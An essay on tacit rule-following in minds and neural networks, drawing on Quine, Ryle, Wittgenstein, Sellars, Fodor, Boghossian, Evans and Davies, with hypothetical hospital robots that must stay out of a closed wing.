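# Tacit rule-following: whether minds and networks can keep to a boundary they do not represent

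## Conforming to a rule, being guided by it, and stating it

Tacit rule-following is behaviour that keeps to a rule that the agent cannot state and that may not be stated anywhere inside the agent. The standard example is speaking a native language. English speakers put their words in grammatical order, but few of them could write the grammar down. Artificial neural networks raise a similar puzzle because they behave in orderly ways that nobody wrote into them. The puzzle matters in practice because it bears on whether anyone can rely on an agent to keep to a boundary that the agent does not represent.

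Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry samples and linen, and the robot must never enter one closed wing. This rule divides the robot's possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones. The boundary is the line between those two groups of actions, not the doorway or the tape across it, because the rule forbids entering the wing by any route. A crossing is any forbidden action, whatever means the agent uses, so a robot that rides a goods lift up into the wing has crossed the boundary without going near the door.

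A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that the glass can have this disposition without ever shattering, and that packing material can keep it whole even when it is struck. Some philosophers would say that the wrapped glass has only a narrower disposition, to break when struck without the packing. Something can also break when struck without being fragile. In David Lewis's example, a man who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it, so the dish would break if struck even though it is not fragile. Past behaviour is therefore an uncertain guide to whether something has a disposition.

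A claim about a disposition also needs to specify the circumstances. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, remarked that solubility would be an idle notion if it meant the probability of dissolving, with no mention of water. Similarly, "The robot is disposed to stay out of the wing" is incomplete until someone adds the circumstances, such as when it is at the taped door, in good light, on an ordinary delivery.

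The last basic term is representation. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for something else, often something outside the system. They can be wrong, as when a scrub jay is mistaken about where its food is. On a widely held view, they must also be useful to something within the system. The rings in a tree stump match the tree's age, and a forester can read them, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. A robot's map meets both conditions because it can be out of date and the robot's route planner uses it.

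Much competent behaviour may not require the representation one would expect. Martínez gives the example of catching a ball. A fielder could work out where the ball will land and go there, or could run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity. With the second method, the fielder reaches the right spot without calculating where it is. Cognitive scientists disagree about how common such methods are.

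### Three relations to a rule

The weakest relation an agent can have to a rule is to conform to it, which means behaving as the rule requires, whatever the cause. Quine called this "fitting", meaning that the rule truly describes the behavior, and contrasted it with "guiding", in which the rule is a cause of the behavior.

He illustrated the difference with two imaginary Danish schools. Boys in one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys in the other learn it from a streamlined modern grammar. Exactly the same sentences are well formed under both grammars, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

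Quine held that a rule guides an agent only if the agent knows the rule and can state it. He noted that the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something between this and mere conformity, namely rules that native speakers heed without being able to state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. If two grammars allow the same sentences, we cannot tell which one guides a speaker from the sentences the speaker accepts. The evidence would have to come from some other disposition, such as a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others.

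In *Understanding "Rules"*, the psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998) asked what it means to say that behaviour is guided by a rule and not merely describable by one. Planets are their plainest case of the merely describable. Physical laws describe the orbits very well, but planets do not use those laws to steer. The tax system is a case of guidance, because documents that set out the law cause people to pay particular sums.

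Their example of two drivers is more useful because both drivers behave the same way outwardly. One stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations. The other has never heard of them and stops because the colour intrigues him. Both conform to the rule "if a traffic light is red, then stop", but only the first follows it, because her knowledge of the rule is part of what explains her stopping.

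Something can merely conform to a rule without doing so by luck. Hahn and Chater point out that planets do not have their orbits by accident. A planet stays in its orbit more dependably than any driver obeys the traffic code, although the planet, unlike a driver or a robot, cannot do otherwise. So a lack of guidance does not by itself make an agent unreliable. Its reliability depends on what causes it to conform and whether that cause will persist.

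The strongest relation is explicit representation, in which the agent has an internal item whose content is the rule and can consult it. Hadley (1990), in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, argued that humans sometimes form an explicit internal representation of a rule very rapidly and then follow it. A new porter who hears "stay out of the east wing" can comply immediately, without practice. Hadley contrasted this rapid acquisition with the usual approach of neural network researchers at the time, who embodied rules in the structure of a network that had to grow or train over a considerable period.

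Chomsky was interested in the middle ground between conforming to a rule and stating it, where an agent embodies the rule. In a broad sense, behaviour is rule-guided when it fits a rule because something in the agent represents or embodies that rule. Philosophers have more than one account of embodying a rule. One is tacit knowledge, in the technical sense of an internal causal structure that mirrors the rule's structure without stating it. Another is executing a rule, which is less demanding and requires only that the agent's construction or training makes it do what the rule requires. Hahn and Chater use "rule-guided" more narrowly, only for agents that represent the rule internally. The agent need not be able to put the rule into words, or even be conscious of it.

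### A regularity and a statement of it

Hahn and Chater's analysis relies on an easily forgotten distinction between a regularity, which is a pattern in behaviour, and a statement of the regularity, which describes that pattern. An agent may or may not contain such a statement. Anyone who has spotted a pattern can write it down, imagine the same sentence inside the agent's head, and have what looks like a psychological theory. Hahn and Chater suggest that the ease of doing this probably explains much of the popularity of rule-based theories.

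The English past tense shows why the step needs an argument. Most verbs take "-ed", but some irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing" and "ring". Speakers extend both patterns to words they have never heard, even invented ones like "spling". One theory is that they store a general rule, "add -ed", and special rules for the irregular families. Another is that they store only words, not rules, and inflect a new verb like the known verb that sounds most similar. Speakers who used this method, which psychologists call a nearest-neighbour strategy, might do just as well, because verbs that sound alike tend to form their past tenses alike. They would be relying on the same regularity without storing a statement of it.

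Hahn and Chater allow that the regularity an observer writes down may be spurious, merely correlated with whatever produces the behaviour. For example, someone who watched only the driver who likes pretty colours might conclude that he respects traffic law.

To tell the theories apart, Hahn and Chater propose a test loosely adapted from Chomsky, on which an agent follows a rule if the best available theory of what the agent is doing includes a mental representation of that rule. Any evidence may bear on which theory is best. For example, learners who extract rules may progress at a different speed from learners who store examples, find different words hard, and cope differently with errors in what they hear. The test partly meets Quine's demand, but every verdict remains open to revision when a better theory comes along.

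The theory also has to specify which level of description it applies to. A system of if-then instructions can carry out any computation, so a programmer could write the nearest-neighbour strategy that way. The program still would not form past tenses by rule, because its instructions are about storing and comparing words, and none of them is about "-ed".

It is easy to make the same confusion about neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network as many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. In the most common form of training, a program feeds in examples, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and each time adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network may give the right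 outputs for the training examples and, if all goes well, for new inputs too.

Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, in a 1996 book that Hahn and Chater quote, thought that such a network obviously has rules, because networks compute functions and functions are "nothing if not rules". Hahn and Chater reply that the function is only the regularity in the network's behaviour. If a regularity were enough for having a rule, planets would "have" the laws of gravitation, and there would be no point in asking which systems have rules.

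Hahn and Chater then look through a standard network of the period for a possible statement of a rule. The input and output units represent things, but every theory of the mind has representations of inputs and outputs, and the dispute is about what happens in between. The hidden units in the middle seem to hold intermediate results, whereas a rule should govern the steps from one result to the next. The remaining candidates are the weights, which certainly cause the network to give the right answers. But Hahn and Chater see no reason to call the weights a statement of anything, because doing so adds no predictions to those of the causal explanation.

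Hahn and Chater contrast neural networks with expert systems, which are programs that reason from a stored list of rules. A user can add one rule, and it will combine with the others at once, even across very different subjects. The networks they had in mind learned gradually from experience and generalised best to similar cases. This is a good argument against reading rules into weights without evidence. It does not prove that no network could contain a rule, and Hahn and Chater expected no single answer for all networks. Their comparison is also dated, since a present-day language model can take a new instruction in plain words and act on it immediately.

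### Three questions about one agent

Much of the disagreement about rule-following comes from running three questions together:

- Can the agent state the rule?
- Does anything inside the agent represent the rule?
- Does anything inside the agent represent the circumstances that the rule mentions, such as red lights or closed wings?

Quine's test for guidance depends heavily on whether the agent can state the rule. But a speaker might internally represent a grammatical rule without having conscious access to it, and Hahn and Chater's account allows for this. Conversely, a driver who can recite the traffic code might stop at red lights only because he likes the colour, in which case the rule plays no part in what he does.

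The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a designer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, yet nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". Dennett took this as trouble for the view, defended by Jerry Fodor, that thinking consists of operations on internal representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives Fodor's response, which is to distinguish the representations from the rules for manipulating them. The program explicitly represents the positions on the board. Fodor's theory requires a system to represent a rule explicitly only if the system consults it, and the program never consults a rule about early queens.

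An agent can also have a rule without being able to recognize the circumstances in which it applies. For example, a robot could be given the sentence "do not enter the closed wing", which adequately states a boundary, but have no way to tell where that wing is.

### Three couriers

Three robots carry deliveries in the hospital with the closed wing. After a year of work none of them has ever entered it.

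Robot A has a floor plan with the closed wing marked on it and a written rule against entering that wing. Its route planner checks both before each trip, and the robot can display the rule on request. The robot internally represents both the rule and the place the rule is about.

Robot B runs on a neural network that turns camera images into movements. During training, its engineers penalised it for approaching the red tape at the wing's entrance, and the penalties altered the weights until it turned away. Robot B has no sentence that states the rule. Some pattern of activity in its hidden units may well represent the tape, because it responds to tape, later parts of the network use it in steering, and it could mistake a red scarf on a door handle for tape. This history does not show that any part of the network represents the wing behind the tape. Hahn and Chater would say that the weights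 cause the robot to turn away, but would want further evidence before calling them a statement of what it must not do.

Robot C has a fixed list of distances and turns that takes it from the pharmacy to the open wards and back. The list never leads past the closed wing, because the technician who wrote it knew about the prohibition and planned around it. The robot's compliance is therefore not accidental, even though the robot contains neither the prohibition nor any representation of the wing.

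"Never enters the closed wing" describes all three robots equally well, and a year of perfect conformity cannot show which of them would stay out if someone took down the tape, blocked the usual corridor or closed a different wing. Robot A is not guaranteed to do better than the others. Its map can be out of date, and a written prohibition keeps a robot out only if the planner consults it every time.

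## Why some rules must be followed without being represented

Robot A, the courier with the marked floor plan, consults its written prohibition before every trip. If a route crosses the closed wing, the planner has two statements, "no route may enter the closed wing" and "this route enters the closed wing", but it still has to get from them to rejecting the route. An engineer could write that step down as a third statement, a rule for rejecting any route that a prohibition covers, but the planner would still have to get from the three statements to the rejection.

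Philosophers have found regresses of this kind in reasoning, skilled action, reading signs and learning to speak. They conclude that an agent that follows any rules must follow some without consulting a statement of them.

### A rule of inference as one more premise

The earliest of these arguments is a comic dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles has a fragment of Euclid's geometry in his notebook:

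- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he does not accept that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise does so once Achilles has written it down.

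The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why he must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. He writes this new conditional in the notebook as D, and the Tortoise asks the same question again, which leads to E. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

C is true, and the Tortoise believes it. But as a premise, C is only one more thing to reason from. Someone who moves from A and B to Z is using a rule of inference, and adding premises cannot replace using it. The rule may well be written down, as C is in the notebook, without that statement being how the reasoner reaches Z.

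Philosophers now treat Carroll's dialogue as a classic, but nobody replied to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Carroll left the moral unstated. The philosopher Peter Winch supplied one, that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*).

### Choosing, applying and interpreting a rule

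Carroll's puzzle concerns logic, but Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, found a similar regress in intelligent action of every kind. He argued against a doctrine he called the intellectualist legend, according to which people act intelligently only by first considering a rule or maxim and then putting it into practice. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks.

Ryle pointed out that many intelligent activities have no formulated rules. A witty person makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot give the recipe. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle extracted the rules of reasoning. A defender of the legend can answer that the wit consults his maxims too quickly to notice, so these examples are not decisive. Ryle put more weight on an argument that works however fast the consulting is:

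1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, what to do.
2. Considering what to do is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. By the first premise, considering it intelligently requires an earlier act of intelligent consideration.
4. That earlier act requires another before it, and so on without end.

If the first premise were true, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. Ryle gave two reasons for the second premise. First, an agent has to pick the right maxim. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man has to think of a suitable moral principle rather than a cooking recipe or any of thousands of other irrelevant maxims. Second, a maxim is general and cannot cover every detail of the situation. A soldier can endorse all of Clausewitz's strategic principles and still be a poor general, because he also has to know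 how to apply them.

Ryle thought intelligence requires more than performing well. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls either of them intelligent. He reserved the word for agents who apply standards to what they are doing, which they show by being ready to correct lapses, build on successes and learn from other people's examples. Agents can do this without reciting anything beforehand.

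Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked how a rule could determine what to do even when the agent has it in view. A traveller could take a signpost to mean "go the way the point faces" or "go the opposite way". If the traveller needs an interpretation to choose between these, that interpretation will be more words, which could also be taken in more than one way. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, quotes Wittgenstein's imagined questioner on this difficulty: "Whatever I do is, on some interpretation, in accord with the rule".

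Wittgenstein answered that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. People go by a signpost because they have been trained to react to signposts and because there is a custom of using them. Saul Kripke later drew from these passages a sceptical problem about which rule, if any, a person's dispositions follow.

Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, reads the regress differently, in a way close to Ryle's point about applying maxims. Wittgenstein at one stage imagines a rule whose meaning already fixes every future step, and asks how that would help. On Boghossian's reading, the trouble comes from the rule's generality, not from doubt about what the sign means. Even when a rule is perfectly definite, the agent must still get from it to the particular case.

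### Learning a first language

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, raised the problem for anyone who thinks that people learn to speak by learning rules. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) he set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions.
2. A rule that requires an action is a sentence in a language that has an expression for that action.
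3. So a rule for using the word "red" is a sentence in a language that can describe uses of the word "red". Logicians call such a language a metalanguage.
4. A learner can obey the rule only by understanding the metalanguage.
5. By the first premise, the learner must have learned the metalanguage by obeying its rules, which belong to a further metalanguage, and so on.

Then nobody could learn a first language. The difficulty appears even with a single rule. "When you see something red, say 'red'" helps only a learner who can already tell when something is red.

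An easy way to stop the regress is to weaken the first premise so that the learner only has to conform to the rules, which a child can do without understanding any statement of them. But then it seems to be a coincidence that the child's separate habits together form a language.

Sellars thought that the choice between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it was a false one, because an act can fit a system of behaviour unintentionally and still occur because of the system. The choice assumes that a system can help to explain an act only if the agent has the system in mind and intends to bring it about. On that assumption, an act that fits the system without that intention fits it by accident. Sellars replied that "accidental" can mean either "unintended" or "merely happening to be so", and an act that fits a system unintentionally need not merely happen to fit it.

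Sellars's example was the dance of the honeybee. A bee returning from a clover field makes a series of turns and wiggles that form a complex pattern. The bee does not picture the dance and set out to perform it, but it would be wrong to say that the wiggles form a dance by chance. On Sellars's account, when some bees first moved in this pattern, their movements did not occur because of the pattern. But the "wiring diagram" that produced the dance helped groups of bees survive, and through heredity and natural selection all bees came to have it. We can therefore say that each wiggle a bee makes today occurs because of its place in the dance.

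This explanation attributes the bees' behavior to a long series of actual dances and their effects on bees' survival, not to an abstract pattern acting on the bees. It also does not require that any mind, the bee's or another's, planned the dance.

Sellars then extended the explanation from evolution to learning. He suggested thinking of one animal as a succession of short-lived animals, each inheriting its behavioural tendencies from the one before. New tendencies correspond to mutations, and natural selection corresponds to the law of effect, the psychological principle that animals tend to repeat behaviour that has brought them rewards. For example, a child gets a smile for saying "red" when looking at a tomato and a correction for saying it when looking at grass. In time the child makes the right moves because they belong to the system of moves that makes up English, without intending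 to produce that system.

Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. In his 1974 definition, which Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce the pattern and extinguished tendencies to depart from it. Obeying a rule is more complex, because it requires both pattern-governed behaviour and an understanding of the rule. Parents can obey rules in this sense, and in later papers Sellars described them as training children to speak in ways the parents know to be correct. This does not restart the regress, because the parents were themselves trained by others as children.

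On this account, Robot B does more than conform, since it turns away at the red tape because doing so reduced penalties during training. Sellars explained how a pattern can shape behaviour, but he gave little detail about what the patterns of a language consist of. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explained the "moves and transitions" on which his theory of meaning depends.

### Where instructions give out

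Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, argued that these arguments do not refute every psychology that explains behaviour by inner instructions. In his deliberately silly story about tying shoes, a little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone wants to tie a shoe, the little man takes down a book on the subject and reads the first instruction, to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button with that label, wheels and levers turn, and the hand takes hold of the lace.

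The story raises the question of how the machinery finds and grips a shoelace. Fodor imagined a foreman in charge of grasping laces, who supervises workers who look for traces of shoelace and bend the fingers. If each worker needed a book and a reader of his own, the series of workers would never end. Fodor's answer was that the division of labour stops at elementary operations, which the nervous system performs because of the way it is built. An instruction to perform one of these operations needs no further instruction on how to carry it out.

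Fodor said the little man was a temporary stand-in for mechanisms that psychologists could not yet describe. The instructions provided the explanation. In a pocket calculator, for example, a program can contain the instruction to add two numbers even though the circuit that adds them contains no instructions about adding.

Fodor also dealt with a variant of Ryle's regress. If a person needed one set of instructions for speaking Latin and another for speaking it well, there would have to be a third set for doing that well. Fodor replied that speaking Latin and speaking it well are the same activity, which a good speaker does better than a poor one.

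In his reply, he accepts that some steps happen without consulting inner instructions, but rejects the further claim that steps never involve them. He is right to reject it, because Ryle's regress gives no reason to think that inner instructions never occur. Ryle himself granted that people often plan before they act.

Tanney (2009) nevertheless thinks, in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, that Fodor missed Ryle's point. She examines the model in Fodor's later book *The Language of Thought*, in which a rational agent lists the available options, predicts and ranks their consequences, and chooses accordingly. A person can do each of these things sensibly or foolishly, so the model assumes the rationality it was meant to explain. Fodor conceded that angels might be rational by reflex, without such calculation, and Tanney replies that humans might then be too. She concludes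 that if built-in causal processes stop the regress in a computer, then computers are a poor model of intelligent activity.

Fodor and Tanney are partly answering different questions, since he asks what produces a piece of behaviour and she asks what makes it right to call it rational. The hospital's question about its couriers is closer to Fodor's, because the managers need to know what keeps a robot out of the wing, whether or not that behaviour should be called intelligent.

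### Whether following a rule blindly is following it

Even if a mechanism can end the regress, the behavior it produces may not be rule-following. Wittgenstein wrote that he obeys a rule "blindly", and Boghossian asks whether that is possible. His example is a person whose rule is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. If a malicious scientist had programmed her brain to make her do this, she would not be following the rule, though her brain might be. She follows it only if she has accepted the rule and it is her reason for replying.

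The rule need not be a good one. A roulette player who accepts the gambler's fallacy has a reason, though a bad one, to bet on black after a run of reds. A calculator has no reasons, but Boghossian allows that it follows the rule for addition in a weaker sense, because its programming explains its answers.

He then lists five claims, which all look plausible but cannot all be true:

1. It is possible to follow rules.
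2. Following a rule is acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule is being in a mental state, such as an intention, whose content is the rule.
4. To act on such a state, one has to infer what the rule requires in the present case.
5. Inferring is itself following a rule.

To apply the email rule, the person must reason that this is an email that has just arrived, so she should answer it. This reasoning follows a rule of inference. By the third claim, she accepts that rule by being in another mental state, and by the fourth, she must make another inference to apply it. This regress resembles Carroll's, but Boghossian takes Carroll's problem to be how anyone could justify a rule of inference. Boghossian's own problem is how anyone could follow a rule at all, so it arises for bad rules as much as for good ones.

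The third claim seems the best one to give up. People would then follow some rules without having a mental state that spells them out. But something must still count as accepting such a rule. Boghossian argues that it cannot be a disposition to do what the rule requires, which is the natural candidate. People make mistakes, so their dispositions do not match the rule exactly, and a rule of logic covers sentences too long for anyone to grasp. He adds that accepting a rule is supposed to explain why a person is disposed to act on it, which it could not do if it were that same disposition, since nothing explains itself.

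One could reply to that last argument that some inner structure might explain a disposition to reason correctly without stating any rule, just as the molecular structure of a glass explains its fragility. The person's acceptance of the rule would be that structure. But the problems about mistakes and very long sentences would remain, and Boghossian thinks they defeat any account that relies on unconscious mechanisms. He ends without a solution. He leaves open the option of dropping the fourth claim and treating acting on a rule as basic, with no inference involved, though he is unsure whether this makes sense.

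In *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, Wright (2007) is more willing to accept blind rule-following and compares two cases to explain where it occurs. In chess, a player may castle if neither the king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and a few other conditions hold. She can check these conditions, combine them with the rule and conclude that she may castle. Someone who had never heard of castling could check the same conditions.

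A similar rule for the word "red" would be that if a thing has a certain feature, it is correct to call it red. But the only feature that fits is being red. To use the rule, a learner would already need the concept that the rule was supposed to teach. In such basic cases, Wright argues, the ability to use the word does not depend on any separate knowledge of the rule: "The knowledge is the competence." Speakers can still be right or wrong about what is red, and they accept correction. But he grants that in a basic case nothing really guides them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are following something.

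Pettit tries to restore the guidance. Like Wright, he starts from rules that people cannot define for themselves, such as the rule for judging whether an activity is a game. A trainer can teach a pigeon to peck at triangular doors of many colours and sizes. Pettit argues that triangularity is then represented in the pigeon but not for the pigeon. The bird cannot attend to the property itself and try to judge correctly whether a door has it. He claims that a simple robot could do the same, and he would count neither as following a rule.

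To show what more is needed, Pettit tells an imaginary history of humanlike creatures. They hunt and gather together, so they have to think about kinds of plant and animal and expect their partners to be thinking of the same kinds. They also teach one another. When two of them disagree about whether something belongs to a kind, they realise that at least one of them must be wrong. Such a creature can try to classify things correctly even though it has no definition to consult.

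A rule-follower need not make a conscious effort every time. Pettit compares habit to a herd of cattle that finds its own way while a cowboy rides behind, ready to turn back any animal that strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato will discover the error on biting into it and then look more carefully. Habitual behaviour counts as rule-following as long as the person is ready to notice such signs and respond. Robot B has the habit but, as far as its training shows, not this readiness. Pettit deliberately leaves aside Boghossian's more general problem, so his account does not explain how a thinker gets from a general rule to a particular case without inference.

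### How far the regress arguments reach

These disputes are about what counts as rule-following, and they do not challenge the conclusion that an agent cannot do everything it does by consulting rules. But that conclusion does not show, for any particular rule, that an agent can keep to it without representing it. Similarly, a dictionary with no circular definitions must leave some words undefined, but that is no reason to leave "ventricle" undefined.

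The regress arguments apply mostly to rules that an agent needs in order to use any other rule. These cover drawing a conclusion, seeing which maxim is relevant, taking a sign in the usual way and using the first words of a language. "Never enter the closed wing" is not one of them. Robot A shows that an agent can satisfy all the arguments with its prohibition written out in full, as long as its machinery gets from the prohibition and the map to rejecting the route. The prohibition is also more like the rule for castling than the rule for "red", because someone who had never heard of it could still find the wing on a map. Wright's reason for denying that the rule for "red" can be separate knowledge therefore does not apply to it.

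None of this proves that a prohibition must be represented. Sellars's account allows that training could make an agent stay out of the wing because staying out belongs to the pattern its trainers rewarded. Whether training has done so in a particular case depends on what the agent encountered in training and how that changed it internally.

The regress arguments concern how rule-following can start and have no bearing on how reliable it is. A calculator adds with almost no errors and never looks up the rule for addition. A gambler who bets on black after every run of reds may also never think of his rule.

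## Tacit knowledge: what it adds to mere conformity

Sellars explained how training can shape behaviour to fit a pattern, but two agents can behave alike after training and still work differently inside. Philosophers use the notion of tacit knowledge to describe such differences. They developed it for language, where the differences are hard to detect because speakers of the same language agree about almost every sentence.

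### Chomsky's claim and Quine's challenge

In the 1960s Noam Chomsky claimed that everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* distinguishes several things this could mean. A speaker of English might know a fact about one sentence, such as that "Mary had a little lamb" is ambiguous. She might also know the rules of English grammar, or even principles that hold for all human languages. It is harder to say that she knows the rules, because they are technical and use concepts most speakers lack.

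The best-known argument for Chomsky's claim is that people have heard only a limited number of sentences, yet they understand almost any new one immediately. They could do this if they worked out a sentence's meaning from its words and their arrangement. This is a good reason to think that something in speakers reflects the structure of their language, but a weaker reason to call it knowledge, since planets conform to physical laws without knowing them.

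Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another and sets no limit on repeating this. "The patient the nurse the doctor called washed slept" is therefore grammatical. It means that the doctor called a nurse, who washed a patient, who slept. Most listeners lose track of it, which Chomsky attributes to limited memory rather than ignorance of English.

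The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it makes claims about competence harder to test, because a linguist can attribute behaviour that conflicts with a claim to performance. It is also of little use to anyone who needs an agent to keep to a boundary. A robot that enters the closed wing because its memory was full has still crossed the boundary, however good its competence.

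Many philosophers objected to saying that speakers "know" their grammar, so Chomsky responded with a technical verb, "cognize". Cognizing is like knowing, except that the speaker need not be conscious of what she cognizes. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, defends Chomsky by comparing cognizing with Descartes's theory of vision. Descartes thought that people judge distance by a calculation like a surveyor's, using the separation and direction of their two eyes, but are aware only of how far away the object looks.

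A new verb for tacit knowledge does not answer Quine's challenge, which is to explain what makes one grammar a native speaker's own if another also fits everything she says and she can state neither. Quine's Danish schoolboys were each guided by the grammar in their textbooks, but native speakers learned from no such book.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor proposed that if the best possible simulation of someone's behaviour is a machine that runs through certain instructions, the person tacitly knows those instructions too. He reasoned that like effects have like causes. But engineers could build a machine for each of the two Danish grammars, and both would accept the same sentences. Fodor's principle doesn't determine which grammar a speaker knows unless the simulation also has to match the speaker in some other respect. Most philosophers think that Chomsky answered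 Quine anyway, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans offered an answer using a tiny imaginary language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, which makes a hundred sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry. The predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

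One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, statements that the theory does not derive from anything else, and each gives the meaning of one sentence. Another theory has twenty axioms, one for each name and one for each predicate. For example, the axiom for "a" is that it refers to John, and the axiom for "F" is that joining "F" to a name makes a sentence that is true if whoever the name refers to is bald. The meaning of "Fa" follows from these two axioms. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences, so a speaker who understands the language conforms to both.

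Evans suggested that tacitly knowing a theory means having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. By "disposition" he meant a real state of the speaker that causes certain responses, not just a tendency to respond that way. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains how we could find evidence of such states when a speaker loses or acquires part of the language.

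Suppose that a stroke destroys whatever underlies the speaker's use of "a". If the twenty-axiom theory describes her correctly, she stops understanding the ten sentences about John ("Fa", "Ga" and so on) but still understands the other ninety. If she has a separate state for every sentence, losing one state makes her stop understanding only one sentence. The two kinds of speaker should also differ in how they learn. A speaker with twenty states who learns an eleventh name can immediately understand ten new sentences, while a speaker with a state for every sentence has to learn each of the ten separately.

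Two speakers who agree about all hundred sentences today can still differ in which sentences they would lose or gain together. Such differences meet Quine's demand for evidence beyond the sentences a speaker accepts.

### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's account in a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a Five per Cent Difference Matter?" He compared the twenty-axiom theory with one that has twenty-one. In the twenty-axiom theory, each of the ten predicate axioms includes an explanation of how to combine its predicate with a name. The twenty-one-axiom theory moves this explanation into a single separate axiom that covers all combinations of a name and a predicate.

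| State that the speaker loses | 100 axioms | 20 axioms | 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state behind one sentence | 1 sentence lost | No such state | No such state |
| The state behind one name or predicate | No such state | 10 sentences lost | 10 sentences lost |
| The state behind combining names with predicates | No such state | No such state | 100 sentences lost |

Davies also looked at how speakers revise what they have learned. Suppose a speaker discovers she has misunderstood "Fa", which means that John used to be bald. If she has a single state for combining names with predicates, she can correct it and reinterpret all hundred sentences together. With twenty states, correcting the state for "F" changes ten sentences, and she still has nine other predicates to correct. A change in all hundred sentences after one lesson would therefore favour the twenty-one-axiom theory. A change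 in only ten would not rule that theory out, because she might have concluded that "F" itself means "used to be bald".

Revision also matters because patterns of loss can mislead. Davies imagined a speaker who stores all hundred meanings separately, in a memory with ten rows and ten columns. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep their contents. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences about John, as if she had lost an axiom for "a". But she has no such axiom, only ten separate entries that depend on the same supply.

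Davies's diagnosis was that the supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells, since it would feed them whatever they held. The difference shows up in revision, because a speaker who learns that "a" refers to Jack and not John would have to rewrite ten cells one by one.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the doubt that someone could invent a similar story about revision, in which ten entries change together for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Davies would need an account of what makes a structure carry information, and he had not given a complete one. Crispin Wright similarly complained that a structure of the right shape might respond only to the forms of words and not to their meanings. Despite these objections, the tests are still useful for ruling theories out. For example, someone who loses ten sentences all at once, and also revises them all at once, is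 probably not working from a list.

### What Davies's definition requires

On Davies's definition, the causal structure inside a person has to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, explains that for each proposition in the theory, the person must have a separate element that mediates causally between the beliefs the proposition connects, and that the pattern of causal relations among these elements must match that of the logical relations among the propositions.

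Davies later applied the idea to rules in neural networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, divides this version into three conditions:

1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
2. Causal systematicity: where several steps from input to output fit one pattern, the same internal mechanism produces all of them. Davies described it as "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
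3. Syntactic structure: all the inputs that fall under the pattern share a property that engages this mechanism.

"Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of an input, not its grammar. The condition follows from the requirement of a single mechanism. A mechanism responds to physical features of its inputs, so the ten sentences about John must share a feature that triggers the one mechanism handling them all. In Evans's language, that feature is the letter "a".

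None of the conditions requires an explicit representation of the rule. The mechanism behind "a" has to make the speaker think of John whenever "a" occurs, and it can do this without containing the sentence "'a' refers to John". Achilles could likewise have drawn his conclusion without writing a rule of inference in his notebook. A speaker who did look up a stored axiom every time could also meet the conditions, since the stored axiom would then be the common cause. (William Ramsey, another philosopher, objects to calling the unwritten version a representation at all.)

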